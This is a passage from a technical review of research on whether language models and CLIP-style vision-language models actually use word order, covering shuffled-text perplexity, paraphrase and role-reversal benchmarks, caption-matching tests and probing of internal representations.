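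extra cost per sentence = log₂(n!) − H(order | words)

The words "dog", "bites" and "man" have six arrangements, so a random shuffle has 2.58 bits of uncertainty about their order. If 90% of normal sentences with these words are "dog bites man" and 10% are "man bites dog", normal order has 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and shuffling adds 2.12 bits. For ten distinct words, the uncertainty of a random shuffle, log₂(10!), is 21.8 bits. Repeated words reduce it somewhat, because swapping two copies of "the" changes nothing.

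A real model captures only some of the regularities of English. Suppose two such models, one trained on normal text and one on shuffled text, are equally good at predicting which words occur, and the second has learned that all arrangements are equally likely. The gap between them is then log₂(n!) minus the number of bits the first model needs to encode the natural order. This is how many bits the first model saves by using natural order, so a better model of English produces a larger gap. The gap also grows if the second model has learned the shuffled text badly, but a gap alone is not evidence that it failed to learn.

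In *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025) cite Kallini and colleagues' random shuffle as an example of how perplexity can mislead when two languages differ in their built-in uncertainty. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) make the related objection that random shuffles contain no structure to learn.

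### What a predictor without the order of earlier words would lose

If a model performs worse on randomly shuffled text than on natural text, this shows that it uses natural word order, but not that it uses the order of the words it has already read. A predictor given only the set of earlier words, without their order, could still predict "bites" after {dog} and "man" after {dog, bites}.

On randomly shuffled text such a predictor would lose nothing, because the order of the earlier words says nothing about the later ones. On normal text, its extra cost is the sum, over all positions in the sentence, of

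H(next word | set of earlier words) − H(next word | earlier words in order)

An invented language has two equally common sentences, "dog bites man who screams" and "man bites dog who howls". The set of earlier words is enough to predict the second, third and fourth words, but before the fifth word that set is the same in both sentences. A predictor that uses the full order can still predict the last word, because the order shows who was bitten. One that uses only the set can do no better than give "screams" and "howls" equal probability, which adds 1 bit of loss. The table compares both predictors with a strict bag-of-words model, which gives every arrangement of a sentence the same probability.

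| Predictor | Cost of normal text | Cost of shuffled text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the order of earlier words | 1.00 bits | 7.91 bits | 6.91 bits |
| Has only the set of earlier words | 2.00 bits | 7.91 bits | 5.91 bits |
| Treats all arrangements as equally likely | 7.91 bits | 7.91 bits | 0 |

The predictor that uses only the set of earlier words would have 86% of the full gap, even though it can't tell who bit whom. GPT-2's large gap therefore rules out the strict bag-of-words model, but not a model that ignores the order of words in its context. Experiments that scrambled only the context, such as the one by Haviv and colleagues, provide evidence against that second model.

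### Fixed rules and the preference for local order

A fixed shuffle doesn't add this uncertainty. If all nine-token sentences are rearranged in the same way, each normal sentence corresponds to exactly one shuffled sentence with the same probability. An ideal learner would then have the same perplexity on both, apart from a small increase from having to learn the rule. So the higher perplexity that Kallini and colleagues found for fixed shuffles does show that GPT-2 learned them less well.

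Someya and colleagues looked for the property that makes some reorderings harder to learn. They trained small Transformers and recurrent networks on a collection of about 200,000 newspaper sentences, in its original order and in 123 reorderings produced by fixed rules. For each version they estimated the local entropy, which is how uncertain the next token is given only the last few tokens. Given the last three tokens, it was 2.92 for normal text, 2.98 for reversed text, 3.76 for the even-odd order and 4.60 for a fixed shuffle. Local entropy accounted for about 91% of the variation in the Transformers' loss and 92% in the recurrent networks'.

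Kallini and colleagues' ranking follows the same pattern. Reversal keeps every word next to its original neighbours, so nearby words remain informative, whereas a fixed shuffle scatters those neighbours. The relationship is only a correlation, and fixed shuffles also differ from normal text in other ways. Bowers and Mitchell point out that using a different shuffle for each sentence length amounts to mixing many languages. An autoregressive model also has to predict each word without being given the sentence's length, which determines the shuffle.

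McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, avoided these complications by using artificial languages with six symbols. They interleaved several independent streams of symbols so that the last k symbols contained no information about the next one. They tested every k from 1 to 8. In the control languages, they placed the same material end to end, so that related symbols were next to each other.

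GPT-2 came within 1% of the lowest possible loss on all the languages, but it learned the interleaved ones more slowly, generally more so as k increased. To predict the next symbol, it had to know which one stood k + 1 places back, so a predictor with only the counts of earlier symbols couldn't have come so close to the minimum. In this simple setting, the preference for local order slowed GPT-2's learning but didn't limit what it could learn. DeBERTa, a masked model, learned the interleaved languages as easily as the controls. The preference may therefore come from predicting text in one direction, although DeBERTa also handles position differently.

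Memory may be another factor. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, point out that many current models have effectively perfect memory over long stretches of text and suggest that a smaller memory might make them favour local order more.

### Larger models fine-tuned on reordered text

*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models of up to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on altered text than on the corresponding control.

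| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen2.5 (0.5B) | Qwen2.5 (7B) | Qwen2.5 (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.4% | 39.3% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 22.5% | 17.0% |
| Even-odd | 30.3% | 15.0% | 13.3% | 12.1% | 10.1% |
| Partial reversal | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| Marker moved four words | 32.9% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.2% |

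Random shuffling raised GPT-2's perplexity from 23.24 to 42.73, an increase of log₂(42.73/23.24), or 0.88, bits per token. Word order could save at most log₂(n!)/n bits per token in a sentence of n distinct tokens, so the share of the possible saving that 0.88 bits represents depends on sentence length. The maximum is 1.1 bits per token for four tokens, 2.2 for ten and 3.1 for twenty.

The Qwen figures are too low to take at face value. The 14-billion-parameter model's perplexity on randomly shuffled text is 3.44, or 1.78 bits per token. BabyLM sentences average about ten words, and the order of ten distinct tokens in a shuffled sentence takes 2.2 bits per token to encode, before counting the bits needed for the words themselves. The reported average may include many tokens that are trivial to predict, such as padding that makes all texts equally long. Such tokens would also shrink the gaps,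 so Qwen's 34 to 39% can't be compared with GPT-2's 84%. Comparisons among the Qwen models are safer because these models share the same data and much the same design.

As the Qwen models grew, the gap for random shuffling rose and the gaps for the fixed rules mostly shrank, though the gap for the fixed shuffle shrank only at 14 billion parameters. Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models rely less on grammar and more on meaning. They think that large models learn a reordered language well if its meaning survives, and that random shuffling destroys the meaning.

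However, the researchers based each language's "semantic coherence" score on whether one could undo the alteration, not on a measurement of meaning. The random shuffle got the lowest score because no rule can undo it. For the same reason, it adds uncertainty that no learner can remove, so the derivation above explains its high perplexity without reference to meaning.

The gap grew because, from the smallest to the largest Qwen model, loss fell by 0.13 bits per token on normal text but by only 0.07 on randomly shuffled text. This suggests that the larger model made more use of word order.

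The shrinking gaps for fixed rules don't mean that the models ignore order either. A model that did would do equally well on fixed and random shuffles, since both keep the same words in each sentence. The smallest Qwen model needed 0.13 fewer bits per token for the fixed shuffle than for the random one, and the largest needed 0.25 fewer. The larger model had evidently learned more about the arbitrary order.

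These models also had a large head start. Developers had trained Llama 3.2 on about 9 trillion tokens and Qwen2.5 on about 18 trillion, nearly all in normal order, before Jia and colleagues fine-tuned them on a collection of about 10 million words. A model that already knows English needs to learn only how the new order relates to the old one. *Language Re-generation* (2026) describes these languages as well-defined problems that networks can in principle solve. The results show that large models adapt well to a learnable rule, but not how easily they would learn a reordered language from scratch.

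Jia and colleagues also switched off parts of individual layers, or added noise to them, and found that perplexity generally changed less in larger models. They see this as further evidence of a shift to meaning, but larger models may just depend less on any single layer.

### Results in other languages

Two studies from 2025 tested whether GPT-2's preference for normal order extends beyond English. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained the model on translations of the same sentences in 12 languages and on nine fixed reorderings of each language. Normal order had the lowest average perplexity in every language except Italian, where swapping neighbouring tokens gave a slightly lower average, but the difference was not significant. Across languages, however, the perplexities of normal and altered versions overlapped. Normal Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher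 perplexity than English shuffled in windows of three tokens.

This overlap is weak evidence about whether models use word order, because languages differ in perplexity for many other reasons, including vocabulary and how the tokenizer splits words. The comparisons within a language are more informative, and their results agree with those of Kallini and colleagues.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, tested nine languages with six alterations each and did not find even this pattern. The natural version had the lower average perplexity over training in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. Natural order had lower perplexity than swapped neighbours in eight of the nine languages, but lower than full reversal in only two.

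The researchers mention several differences from the earlier work that could explain the disagreement, including the tokenizer and the training settings. Their measure may also have contributed, because it averages the difference in perplexity over all of training. Perplexity is very high at the start, so a few early measurements could decide which version scores better. They also appear to have trained each model only once.

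Equal perplexity on natural and reordered text would not be evidence that a model had learned only a bag of words, because all six alterations followed fixed rules. A model that learned those rules would have equal perplexity on both, as would a model that treated all word orders as equally likely. Only a random shuffle would distinguish the two, and Ziv and colleagues did not include one.

Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, varied the amount of disorder gradually. They trained small autoregressive models on speeches from the European Parliament in ten languages, with one fixed arrangement for each sentence length. The probability of choosing an arrangement π was

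P(π) = e^(−θd) / Z

Here d is the number of swaps of neighbouring words needed to restore the original order, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A large positive θ leaves the text almost unchanged, θ = 0 makes every arrangement equally likely, and a large negative θ reverses the sentence. In all ten languages, the loss was highest around θ = 0. The loss was about the same for reversed text as for normal text, typically differing by only 6% of the increase caused by fully irregular order. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, report that reversal had a much larger effect on GPT-2, making the loss up to 2.25 times as high, but they trained only one model per condition.

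Mayer Martins and colleagues moved whole words, while Kallini and colleagues had shuffled tokens, which also breaks words apart. In a direct comparison, shuffling tokens raised the loss more than moving whole words, especially in languages whose words are split into many tokens. Broken words therefore probably account for some of the difficulty in the 2024 experiment, but not all of it, because irregular order still raised the loss when words stayed whole. As a group, languages with relatively free word order, such as Czech and Finnish, were no less affected than languages with a more fixed order, such as English and French.

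## Tests in which only word order changes the meaning

A GPT-type model that predicts normal English better than reordered English must use word order, but it might still misjudge who bit whom in a sentence. A more direct test uses two normal sentences that contain the same words but mean different things. Neither is scrambled, so unfamiliar input can't explain a wrong answer. A model also can't succeed by working out the most likely order of the words, as GPT-2 did with shuffled text, because that order is wrong for one of the two sentences. A model with only a bag of words must give the same answer for both, so it gets at least one wrong if the right answers differ.

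### A worked item from PAWS

Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, use flights as an example. "Flights from New York to Florida" means the same as "flights to Florida from NYC", but not the same as "flights from Florida to New York". A simple bag-of-words score is the cosine similarity between the word counts of two texts, which is 1 when the counts are identical and 0 when the texts share no words:

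cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σbᵢ²)

The first phrase has six words, all different. The phrase for the opposite trip has the same six, so its score is 6/(√6 · √6) = 1. The true paraphrase has five words and shares four of them with the first phrase, so its score is 4/(√6 · √5) = 0.73. The bag of words therefore ranks the wrong phrase above the right one, and any threshold low enough to accept the paraphrase also accepts the opposite trip.

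A model that treats every change of order as a change of meaning would fail too. "In 1953, the team also toured in Australia" keeps its meaning when the date moves to the end, and the bag-of-words score is again 1. PAWS contains 108,463 sentence pairs, including both paraphrases and non-paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues made most of the non-paraphrases by swapping words or names of the same type, and kept only results that a language model rated nearly as probable as the original. They made most of the paraphrases by translating sentences into German and back. Five people judged each pair, and individual judgements matched the majority at least 92% of the time.

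BERT's first results on PAWS looked like those of a bag-of-words model. After fine-tuning on Quora questions, it got over 90% of ordinary Quora pairs right but only 33% of the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answered "same meaning" would have scored almost as well. Fine-tuning had encouraged that answer, because 80% of the roughly 1,000 Quora pairs with identical bags of words were paraphrases. When the researchers added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data, BERT's accuracy rose to 85%. A simple bag-of-words model did not learn the task from the same examples, so BERT could evidently use word order here.

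### Agreement and grammatical pairs

Word order can also determine whether a verb should be singular or plural. "The author near the senators" needs "is", while "the senators near the author" needs "are", although the two phrases have the same bag of words. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016) introduced a test of this kind for recurrent networks, using sentences with distracting nouns between the subject and the verb. A network trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance when these nouns differed in number from the subject, while networks trained directly on agreement did better.

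With a single distracting noun, a bag-of-words model would score at chance, not below it, because the bag contains one singular and one plural noun and nothing to show which the verb should match. A network that followed the nearest noun would be wrong every time, but it would still be using local order. With several distracting nouns, a bag-of-words model could also score below chance by matching the verb to the majority of the nouns.

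The review *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) describes a later study by Gulordava and colleagues in which recurrent networks trained only to predict the next word had high agreement accuracy in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. The earlier failure was therefore not a general limit of next-word prediction. The masked model RoBERTa also did well, except when researchers had pretrained it on shuffled sentences.

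*BLiMP* (2019) extended the method to 12 areas of English grammar, with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence, and a model passes if it gives the acceptable one a higher probability. The test needs no fine-tuning.

Not every BLiMP pair tests word order. "Rachelle had bought those chair" is wrong because "those" needs a plural noun, and a model could detect that there isn't one from the bag of words alone. A high overall score is therefore weaker evidence that a model knows word order than a high score on pairs whose two sentences contain the same words. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) also objects that BLiMP's template-generated sentences have little structural variety and often describe implausible events.

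Implausible content would be a serious problem if models couldn't distinguish an odd event from a grammatical error. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested this. It fitted probes to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences about plausible events, then applied them to sentences about implausible ones. A probe that only detected oddness should have failed, since all the new sentences were odd. The probes did somewhat worse on the new sentences, but their pattern of performance across sentence types was similar, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.96 depending on the model.

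### False conclusions from overlapping words

In natural language inference, a conclusion often repeats the words of a premise that implies it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that classifiers had learned to rely on this overlap, so they built a test set, HANS, from cases in which relying on it gives the wrong answer. They distinguished three misleading rules, which the example sentences below illustrate.

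| Rule | Premise | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: accept a conclusion if all its words are in the premise | The judge thanked the lawyer | The lawyer thanked the judge |
| Subsequence: accept any unbroken run of words from the premise | The lawyer near the judge slept | The judge slept |
| Constituent: accept any complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the lawyer slept, the judge left | The lawyer slept |

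In all three examples, every word of the conclusion is also in the premise, so a model that only measured word overlap would accept them all. But only the lexical overlap rule is purely bag-of-words. A model must detect which words are next to each other to follow the subsequence rule, and some sentence structure to follow the constituent rule.

BERT and other models fine-tuned on MNLI did very poorly on HANS. As with PAWS, these classifiers had learned from data in which a shortcut usually worked. Their failures show that they did not identify who did what, but a low overall score doesn't mean they ignored word order altogether.

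### Role reversal in models of 2025 and 2026

Accuracy on plausible sentences alone is weak evidence that a model uses word order, because the unordered words and some general knowledge are often enough to work out who did what to whom. A model that ignored the order of "the dog bit the man" could still name the dog as the biter, because dogs bite people more often than people bite dogs. The same guess would be wrong for "the man bit the dog".

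*What Makes Language Models Good-enough?* (2024) introduced 640 implausible sentences, made by swapping the living and non-living participants in ordinary events, as in "The ball kicked the boy". *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, 2026) used sentences from this dataset to test seven models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3. For example, after reading "The cocktail blended the bartender", a model had to answer whether the bartender had blended the cocktail.

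They first tested the models without any added difficulty and kept, for each model, only the sentence types on which it was at least 80% accurate. Six of the eight types passed for most models, five for DeepSeek-V3 and three for Gemma-3. A bag-of-words model could not have passed with simple active sentences, because it would answer the question about the bartender the same way after the normal sentence and the reversed one, so its accuracies on the two would add up to 100%. All seven models fell below 80% on sentences with two objects in a row, such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter", which people also often misread.

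Emura and Sugawara then inserted sums between the words, so that a sentence began "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender". The models had to ignore the sums in one condition and solve them in another. Solving them made GPT-4o less accurate on implausible sentences for four of the six types. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini showed a similar but much smaller effect and stayed close to 100% accuracy. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3 generally did worse with the sums present, whether or not they had to solve them.

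Plausibility also mattered more to people when they had to solve sums. Among the 14 participants whose data the researchers kept, the advantage of plausible over implausible sentences was 2.5 points without sums, 3.5 points when they ignored the sums and 6.4 points when they solved them. The group was too small for a statistical test.

The models' errors depended on both plausibility and the order of the main words. GPT-4o often misread passives such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail", which without "was" and "by" reads as a plausible active sentence, "The bartender blended the cocktail". For GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, errors were most common in sentences such as "The chef sent the friend to the gift", whose main words also form a plausible sequence. A model that combined a bag of words with world knowledge would misread "The cocktail blended the bartender" just as often as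 the passive, since both contain the same main words. These models evidently used the order of the main words and neglected the small words that change what the order means. A tendency to answer "yes" may also have contributed, because the three models made more of these errors when the right answer was "no".

World knowledge is little help in interpreting a sentence whose verb is invented. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) describes experiments with the made-up verb "blorked". People were about equally accurate on active and passive sentences, but language models were reliably less accurate on passives. Plausibility can't easily explain this difference, so the passive itself seems to cause some of the models' difficulty.

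Nested clauses are a harder test. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, wrote 360 sentences with one to six nested clauses, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed". In half of them, they swapped the verbs among the participants to make the events implausible, as in "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted". The table gives the accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the simplest questions, about who did what, with and without reasoning before answering.

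| Nested clauses | Plausible, no reasoning | Implausible, no reasoning | Plausible, reasoning | Implausible, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

Without reasoning, Claude's accuracy depended more on a sentence's plausibility as its structure became harder to follow. Reasoning nearly removed the gap between plausible and implausible sentences, so the model could usually work out who did what when it was allowed to reason. However, reasoning helped Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek more with plausible sentences than with implausible ones. In one case, Gemini answered that no one in the sentence read the mailman his rights, although the structure clearly showed that the teacher did.

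The effect also depended on the type of question. Averaged over all question types and the three models without reasoning, the models did only about 9 points better with plausible sentences at six clauses. On questions about the consequences of an event, they did better with implausible sentences (20.4% against 14.8%). The two sets of sentences don't contain the same words, so this is not a strict test of word order. Unusual verbs such as "neighed at" may also have added difficulty.

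Models don't always use plausibility when it could help. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) finds that people use it to decide which part of an ambiguous sentence a phrase belongs to, but language models don't do so reliably. In the role-reversal tests, errors mostly favor the plausible reading when the sentence is complex or the model has another task to do. Simple reversals cause few errors, even though the models tested are older than the leading ones of late 2026.

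### Why matching captions to images rewards ignoring order

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the clearest case of a model learning something close to a bag of words, though its training differs from a language model's. It has one encoder for text and one for images. Each turns its input into a single vector, and the cosine similarity of two vectors measures how well a caption fits an image. In training, the model computes all N² similarities between the N images and N captions in a batch. The loss falls as the matching pairs become more similar relative to the mismatched pairs.

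Suppose a batch contains photographs of a horse eating grass, a kitchen and a bus. The word "horse" is enough to identify the caption for the first photograph. Word order would matter only if the batch also contained a caption like "the grass is eating the horse". Captions collected from the web almost never include such reversals, so encoding word order barely reduces the loss.

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested this explanation by shuffling the words of every caption in two standard collections. CLIP and most of the similar models tested were only slightly worse at matching the shuffled captions with their images. The paper also cites Tejankar and colleagues (2021), who replaced captions with bags of words in training and found that the resulting model classified images almost as well.

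To test the models on word order, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built ARO, a benchmark for attribution, relation and order with more than 50,000 cases. Each case has one image, one correct caption and one or more reordered captions. They then fine-tuned CLIP to produce a model they called NegCLIP. For each caption in a batch, they added a wrong caption with two parts swapped, so each of the N images was compared with 2N captions. They also added similar images.

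| ARO task | Choices | Chance | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | "the horse is eating the grass" or "the grass is eating the horse" | 50% | 63% | 81% |
| Attribution | "the crouched cat and the open door" or "the open cat and the crouched door" | 50% | 62% | 71% |
| COCO Order | One caption and four reordered versions | 20% | 46% | 86% |
| Flickr30k Order | One caption and four reordered versions | 20% | 59% | 91% |

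CLIP beat chance on all four tasks, so it was not a strict bag-of-words model, but its margin was small where two sensible words had swapped places. BLIP chose the right caption in 88% of the attribution cases but did little better than chance on verbs, and gave "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81% for a picture of a horse eating grass. Flava scored only 25% on relations. A bag-of-words model would have scored about 50% by chance, so Flava's errors must have had some other source.

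### Captions that are wrong without the image

A reader can reject the caption "the grass is eating the horse" without seeing the image. *SugarCrepe* (2023) showed that a "blind" model, which never received the image, could also pick out the correct captions in existing benchmarks of this type, and that it outperformed many models that had access to the images. A high score may therefore reflect knowledge of which sentences are normal rather than a comparison between the sentence and the scene.

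This objection applies more to NegCLIP's success than to CLIP's failure. NegCLIP may have learned to reject captions that look swapped, whatever the image shows. But the objection makes CLIP's low score more striking, because a model could have scored well using only knowledge of normal English.

SugarCrepe's own wrong captions are fluent and sensible, so they are harder to reject without the image. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) compared CLIP and NegCLIP on SugarCrepe. On captions with swapped elements, CLIP scored 62% and NegCLIP 75%. This 13-point gain is smaller than the 18 points on ARO's relation task and far smaller than the 38 points they measured on COCO Order. NegCLIP's improvement on ARO therefore probably came partly, but not entirely, from recognising odd captions.

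Each of the 400 items in the benchmark *Winoground* (2022) has two captions and two images. In one item, the captions reverse which of two people kisses the other, and each caption is correct for one of the images. A model that ignored the images would choose the same caption for both images and so fail.

Winoground has three scores. An item passes "Text" if each image is more similar to its own caption than to the other caption. It passes "Image" if each caption is more similar to its own image than to the other image, and "Group" if it meets both conditions. If the four similarities are random, the chance of passing is 25% for Text and for Image. The chance for Group is one in six, or 17%, because the two correct pairings must have the two highest similarities. A strict bag-of-words encoder would produce identical vectors for the two captions and fail every item.

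Anudeep and Poddar (2026) measured these scores in *Where Compositionality Hides* for three versions of CLIP and two of a similar model, SigLIP. Text scores were between 28 and 37%, only slightly above chance, and group scores were between 7 and 12%, clearly below chance.

A low Group score can have a cause other than word order, because one image may be more similar to both captions than the other image is. Suppose the first image has similarities of 0.30 and 0.29 with the first and second captions, and the second image has 0.25 and 0.26. Each image is more similar to its own caption than to the other, so the item passes Text. But the second caption is more similar to the first image (0.29) than to its own (0.26), so the item fails Image and Group. Each image's similarity to its own caption is only 0.01 higher than to the other caption, while the first image's average similarity to the captions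 is 0.04 higher than the second's.

Anudeep and Poddar found that in 60 to 64% of Image failures, the two correct pairings had a higher total similarity than the two wrong ones, but one image scored higher with both captions. Over all items, the correct pairings had the higher total in 65 to 70% of cases, against 50% by chance. When the researchers removed from each image vector the component that the two captions shared, the Group score rose exactly to the Text score, for instance from 9 to 31% in one version of CLIP. In the remaining 69% of items, at least one image was more similar to the wrong caption. The similarities these models compute therefore reflect word order, but weakly.

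Some Winoground items are hard for other reasons. According to an earlier analysis cited in *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023), 19.5% of them require complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text. On a subset of items that depend on pragmatics, people had a Group score of only 41%. On items whose two images came from the same series, people scored 91% and the original CLIP scored zero.

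### Text embeddings for search

Search systems often use text-embedding models to turn a query and each document into vectors, then return the documents whose vectors are most similar to the query's. Developers usually train these models much as OpenAI trained CLIP, by making a query's vector more similar to the vector of a relevant text than to those of other texts. The other texts seldom contain the same words in a different order, so training again gives little reward for encoding word order.

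Jina AI reports that its embedding model jina-embeddings-v3 gives "Berlin is the capital of Germany" and a scrambled version of the sentence a cosine similarity of 0.93. Such a high score is acceptable when a user types words in the wrong order and still wants the right page, but it would be a problem if a search for flights from Florida returned flights to Florida.

A single cosine value is also hard to interpret without knowing how similar the model's vectors are in general. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) reports a test of models not trained for search, using different degrees of reordering. BERT's averaged vectors had a similarity of 0.89 with the original when blocks of eight words changed places, and 0.72 after a full word shuffle. For T5, the values were 0.91 and 0.73. GPT-2's averaged vectors changed less, although its predictions depend strongly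 on word order. Averaged vectors can therefore be very similar even when a model uses them very differently.

Other evidence suggests that common tests of embeddings need little word order. *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025) takes one fixed vector per word from a Transformer-based embedding model and represents each sentence as the average of its word vectors, which makes it a bag of words. This method did better than its baselines on both single-language and multilingual sentence-level tasks. The paper acknowledges that the method is limited on tasks that require understanding a long context.

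### Objective or architecture?

CLIP's text encoder is a Transformer much like GPT-2, with position vectors and a causal mask, so it has full access to word order. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) reports that swapping the first two sentences of a long caption made all four tested models worse at finding the caption for an image, by as much as 8.5% for SigLIP2. The first sentence usually summarised the scene, so the drop may show that the models give more weight to early text, not that they use grammar.

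Koishigarina and colleagues tested whether CLIP's encoders lose the information about which colour belongs to which object, or whether the matching step fails to use it. They used scenes of coloured shapes, for which "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere" are equally plausible. CLIP chose the right caption in 58% of test cases, barely above chance. But a probe on the text vector alone could identify the colour of a given object almost perfectly, and a probe on the image vector was right 96% of the time.

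They then left both encoders unchanged and trained a single matrix A to transform the text vector before the comparison:

score = image vector · (A × text vector)

This raised accuracy on the coloured shapes from 58 to 95%. The gain can't come from rejecting odd captions without looking at the image, because neither caption is odd. On ARO's relation task, a similar matrix raised accuracy from 63 to 82%, about as high as retraining the whole network had. CLIP's vectors therefore already contained most of the necessary information, but CLIP's original training had not aligned that information across text and images.

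One of their controls limits what the text probe can show. They trained new encoders only to list the colours in a scene, without linking them to objects, and a probe on the text vectors was still right 85% of the time. A Transformer can therefore carry information about order that its training never required, as in causal models with random weights. The matrix is better evidence because it shows that a small change to the matching step makes the information useful.

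Whether a model learns word order depends on its training examples as well as the type of objective. NegCLIP still learned by matching captions to images, but its batches contained wrong answers that only order could rule out. BERT's accuracy rose from 33 to 85% after researchers added PAWS examples to its training data, with the objective unchanged. In both cases the architecture stayed the same, and the model became much more sensitive to order once ignoring it increased the loss. In next-word prediction, ignoring order routinely increases the loss, because the words that can follow "the dog bit" differ from those that can follow "bit the dog".

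Architecture limits what a model can learn about word order, as the simple bag-of-words model's failure on PAWS shows. Among models that can represent word order, the training task and its examples account for most of the difference in these comparisons. The difference between CLIP and GPT-type models is harder to interpret because they also differ in size, in the length of their training texts and in whether they must compress a text into one vector. A fair comparison would train the same network on the same captions, once to match them to images and once to predict the next word.

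## Word order inside the model's representations

Behavioural tests show whether a model's output depends on word order, but not where in the network this happens or how much of the model's internal state concerns order. To find out, researchers examine the vectors and attention weights that the model computes as it processes text. They can test whether information about order is present (a probe can extract it), whether it dominates (reordering a sentence changes its vector a lot), and whether it affects the output (altering it inside the network changes what the model does).

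CLIP's text vectors contained almost perfect information about which colour belonged to which object, but this had little effect on which captions CLIP selected. Similarly, a few attention heads captured who did what to whom, but the vector for the whole sentence changed little when the participants swapped roles.

### A noun's usual role and its actual role

Given the words "chef", "onion" and "chopped", most people would guess that the chef did the chopping. A probe for grammatical subjects can therefore score well on ordinary sentences even if the model doesn't use word order. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) avoided this problem in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order... except when it matters* by testing nouns in unusual roles, as in "The onion chopped the chef".

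The researchers trained a separate probe on each layer of BERT and GPT-2 to distinguish subjects from objects, using 864 examples of each from ordinary English text. They trained another probe for the same task on the models' fixed word vectors, which contain no information about context or position, and treated its guess as the noun's usual role. They then looked separately at nouns whose role in the sentence matched this guess and nouns whose role did not.

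When a noun's actual role matched its usual one, the probes were accurate at every layer. When the two differed, probes on the early layers predicted the usual role, and only from the middle layers on did they reliably identify the actual one. Most nouns in ordinary text are in their usual role, so averaging over all of them would have made even the lowest layers appear to encode the sentence's grammar.

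Papadimitriou and colleagues also swapped the subject and object in sentences from their collection. In the later layers, the probes usually gave the right role both before and after the swap. Both versions have the same bag of words, and every token in BERT can draw on the whole sentence, so only word order can explain why the probes' answers changed. The probes learned from ordinary sentences, so they can't have picked up a special rule for the swapped ones.

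The result is weaker evidence that GPT-2 represents word order. Because of the causal mask, the vector for "onion" in "The onion chopped the chef" depends only on "the" and "onion". In "The chef chopped the onion", it also depends on "chef" and "chopped". A model that ignored the order of earlier words could still distinguish the two sentences.

The probes might have detected only whether a noun came early or late in the sentence. A control experiment trained and tested probes on sentences whose words had been moved by at most two places, so early words mostly stayed early. For nouns in unusual roles, these probes did no better than chance, so rough position was not enough and the finer word order mattered. The probing results show that BERT's later layers contain information about a noun's actual role, but not that BERT uses it for any particular task.

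### What grammar probes detect

A trained probe may learn part of the task itself, which is one reason models pretrained on shuffled text scored surprisingly well on grammar probes. In *Shaking Syntactic Trees on the Sesame Street*, Taktasheva, Mikhailov and Artemova (2021) used methods that need no training. One method treated the attention weights between words as the strengths of possible links, and selected the set of links that joined all the words with the greatest total weight. They then counted how many of these links matched the sentence's grammatical structure.

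They applied this to mBERT and to the encoder of mBART, a multilingual encoder-decoder model, in English, Swedish and Russian. Each sentence had an altered version, of one of these kinds:

- **Phrase changed:** "He did not go school to yesterday"
- **Clause moved:** "That she has been resurrected he manages to tell her"
- **All words shuffled:** "Wanted London go she to to"

Changing a phrase or moving a clause had little effect on the links. In one Swedish sentence, the method found 86% of the links both before and after a phrase change. Shuffling all the words had a much larger effect, lowering the score by 33 points in one example. By other measures, the models' representations of normal and altered sentences became less alike towards the output layer. Taktasheva and colleagues cite a similar finding for BERT by Alleman and colleagues (2021), who also used changes based on phrase structure.

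The researchers concluded that the models barely use position to build grammatical structure, because replacing the position vectors with zeros or random numbers made little difference to the scores. But the scores don't measure the direction or type of each link. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" both link each noun to the verb, so a model could get every link right without representing who bit whom.

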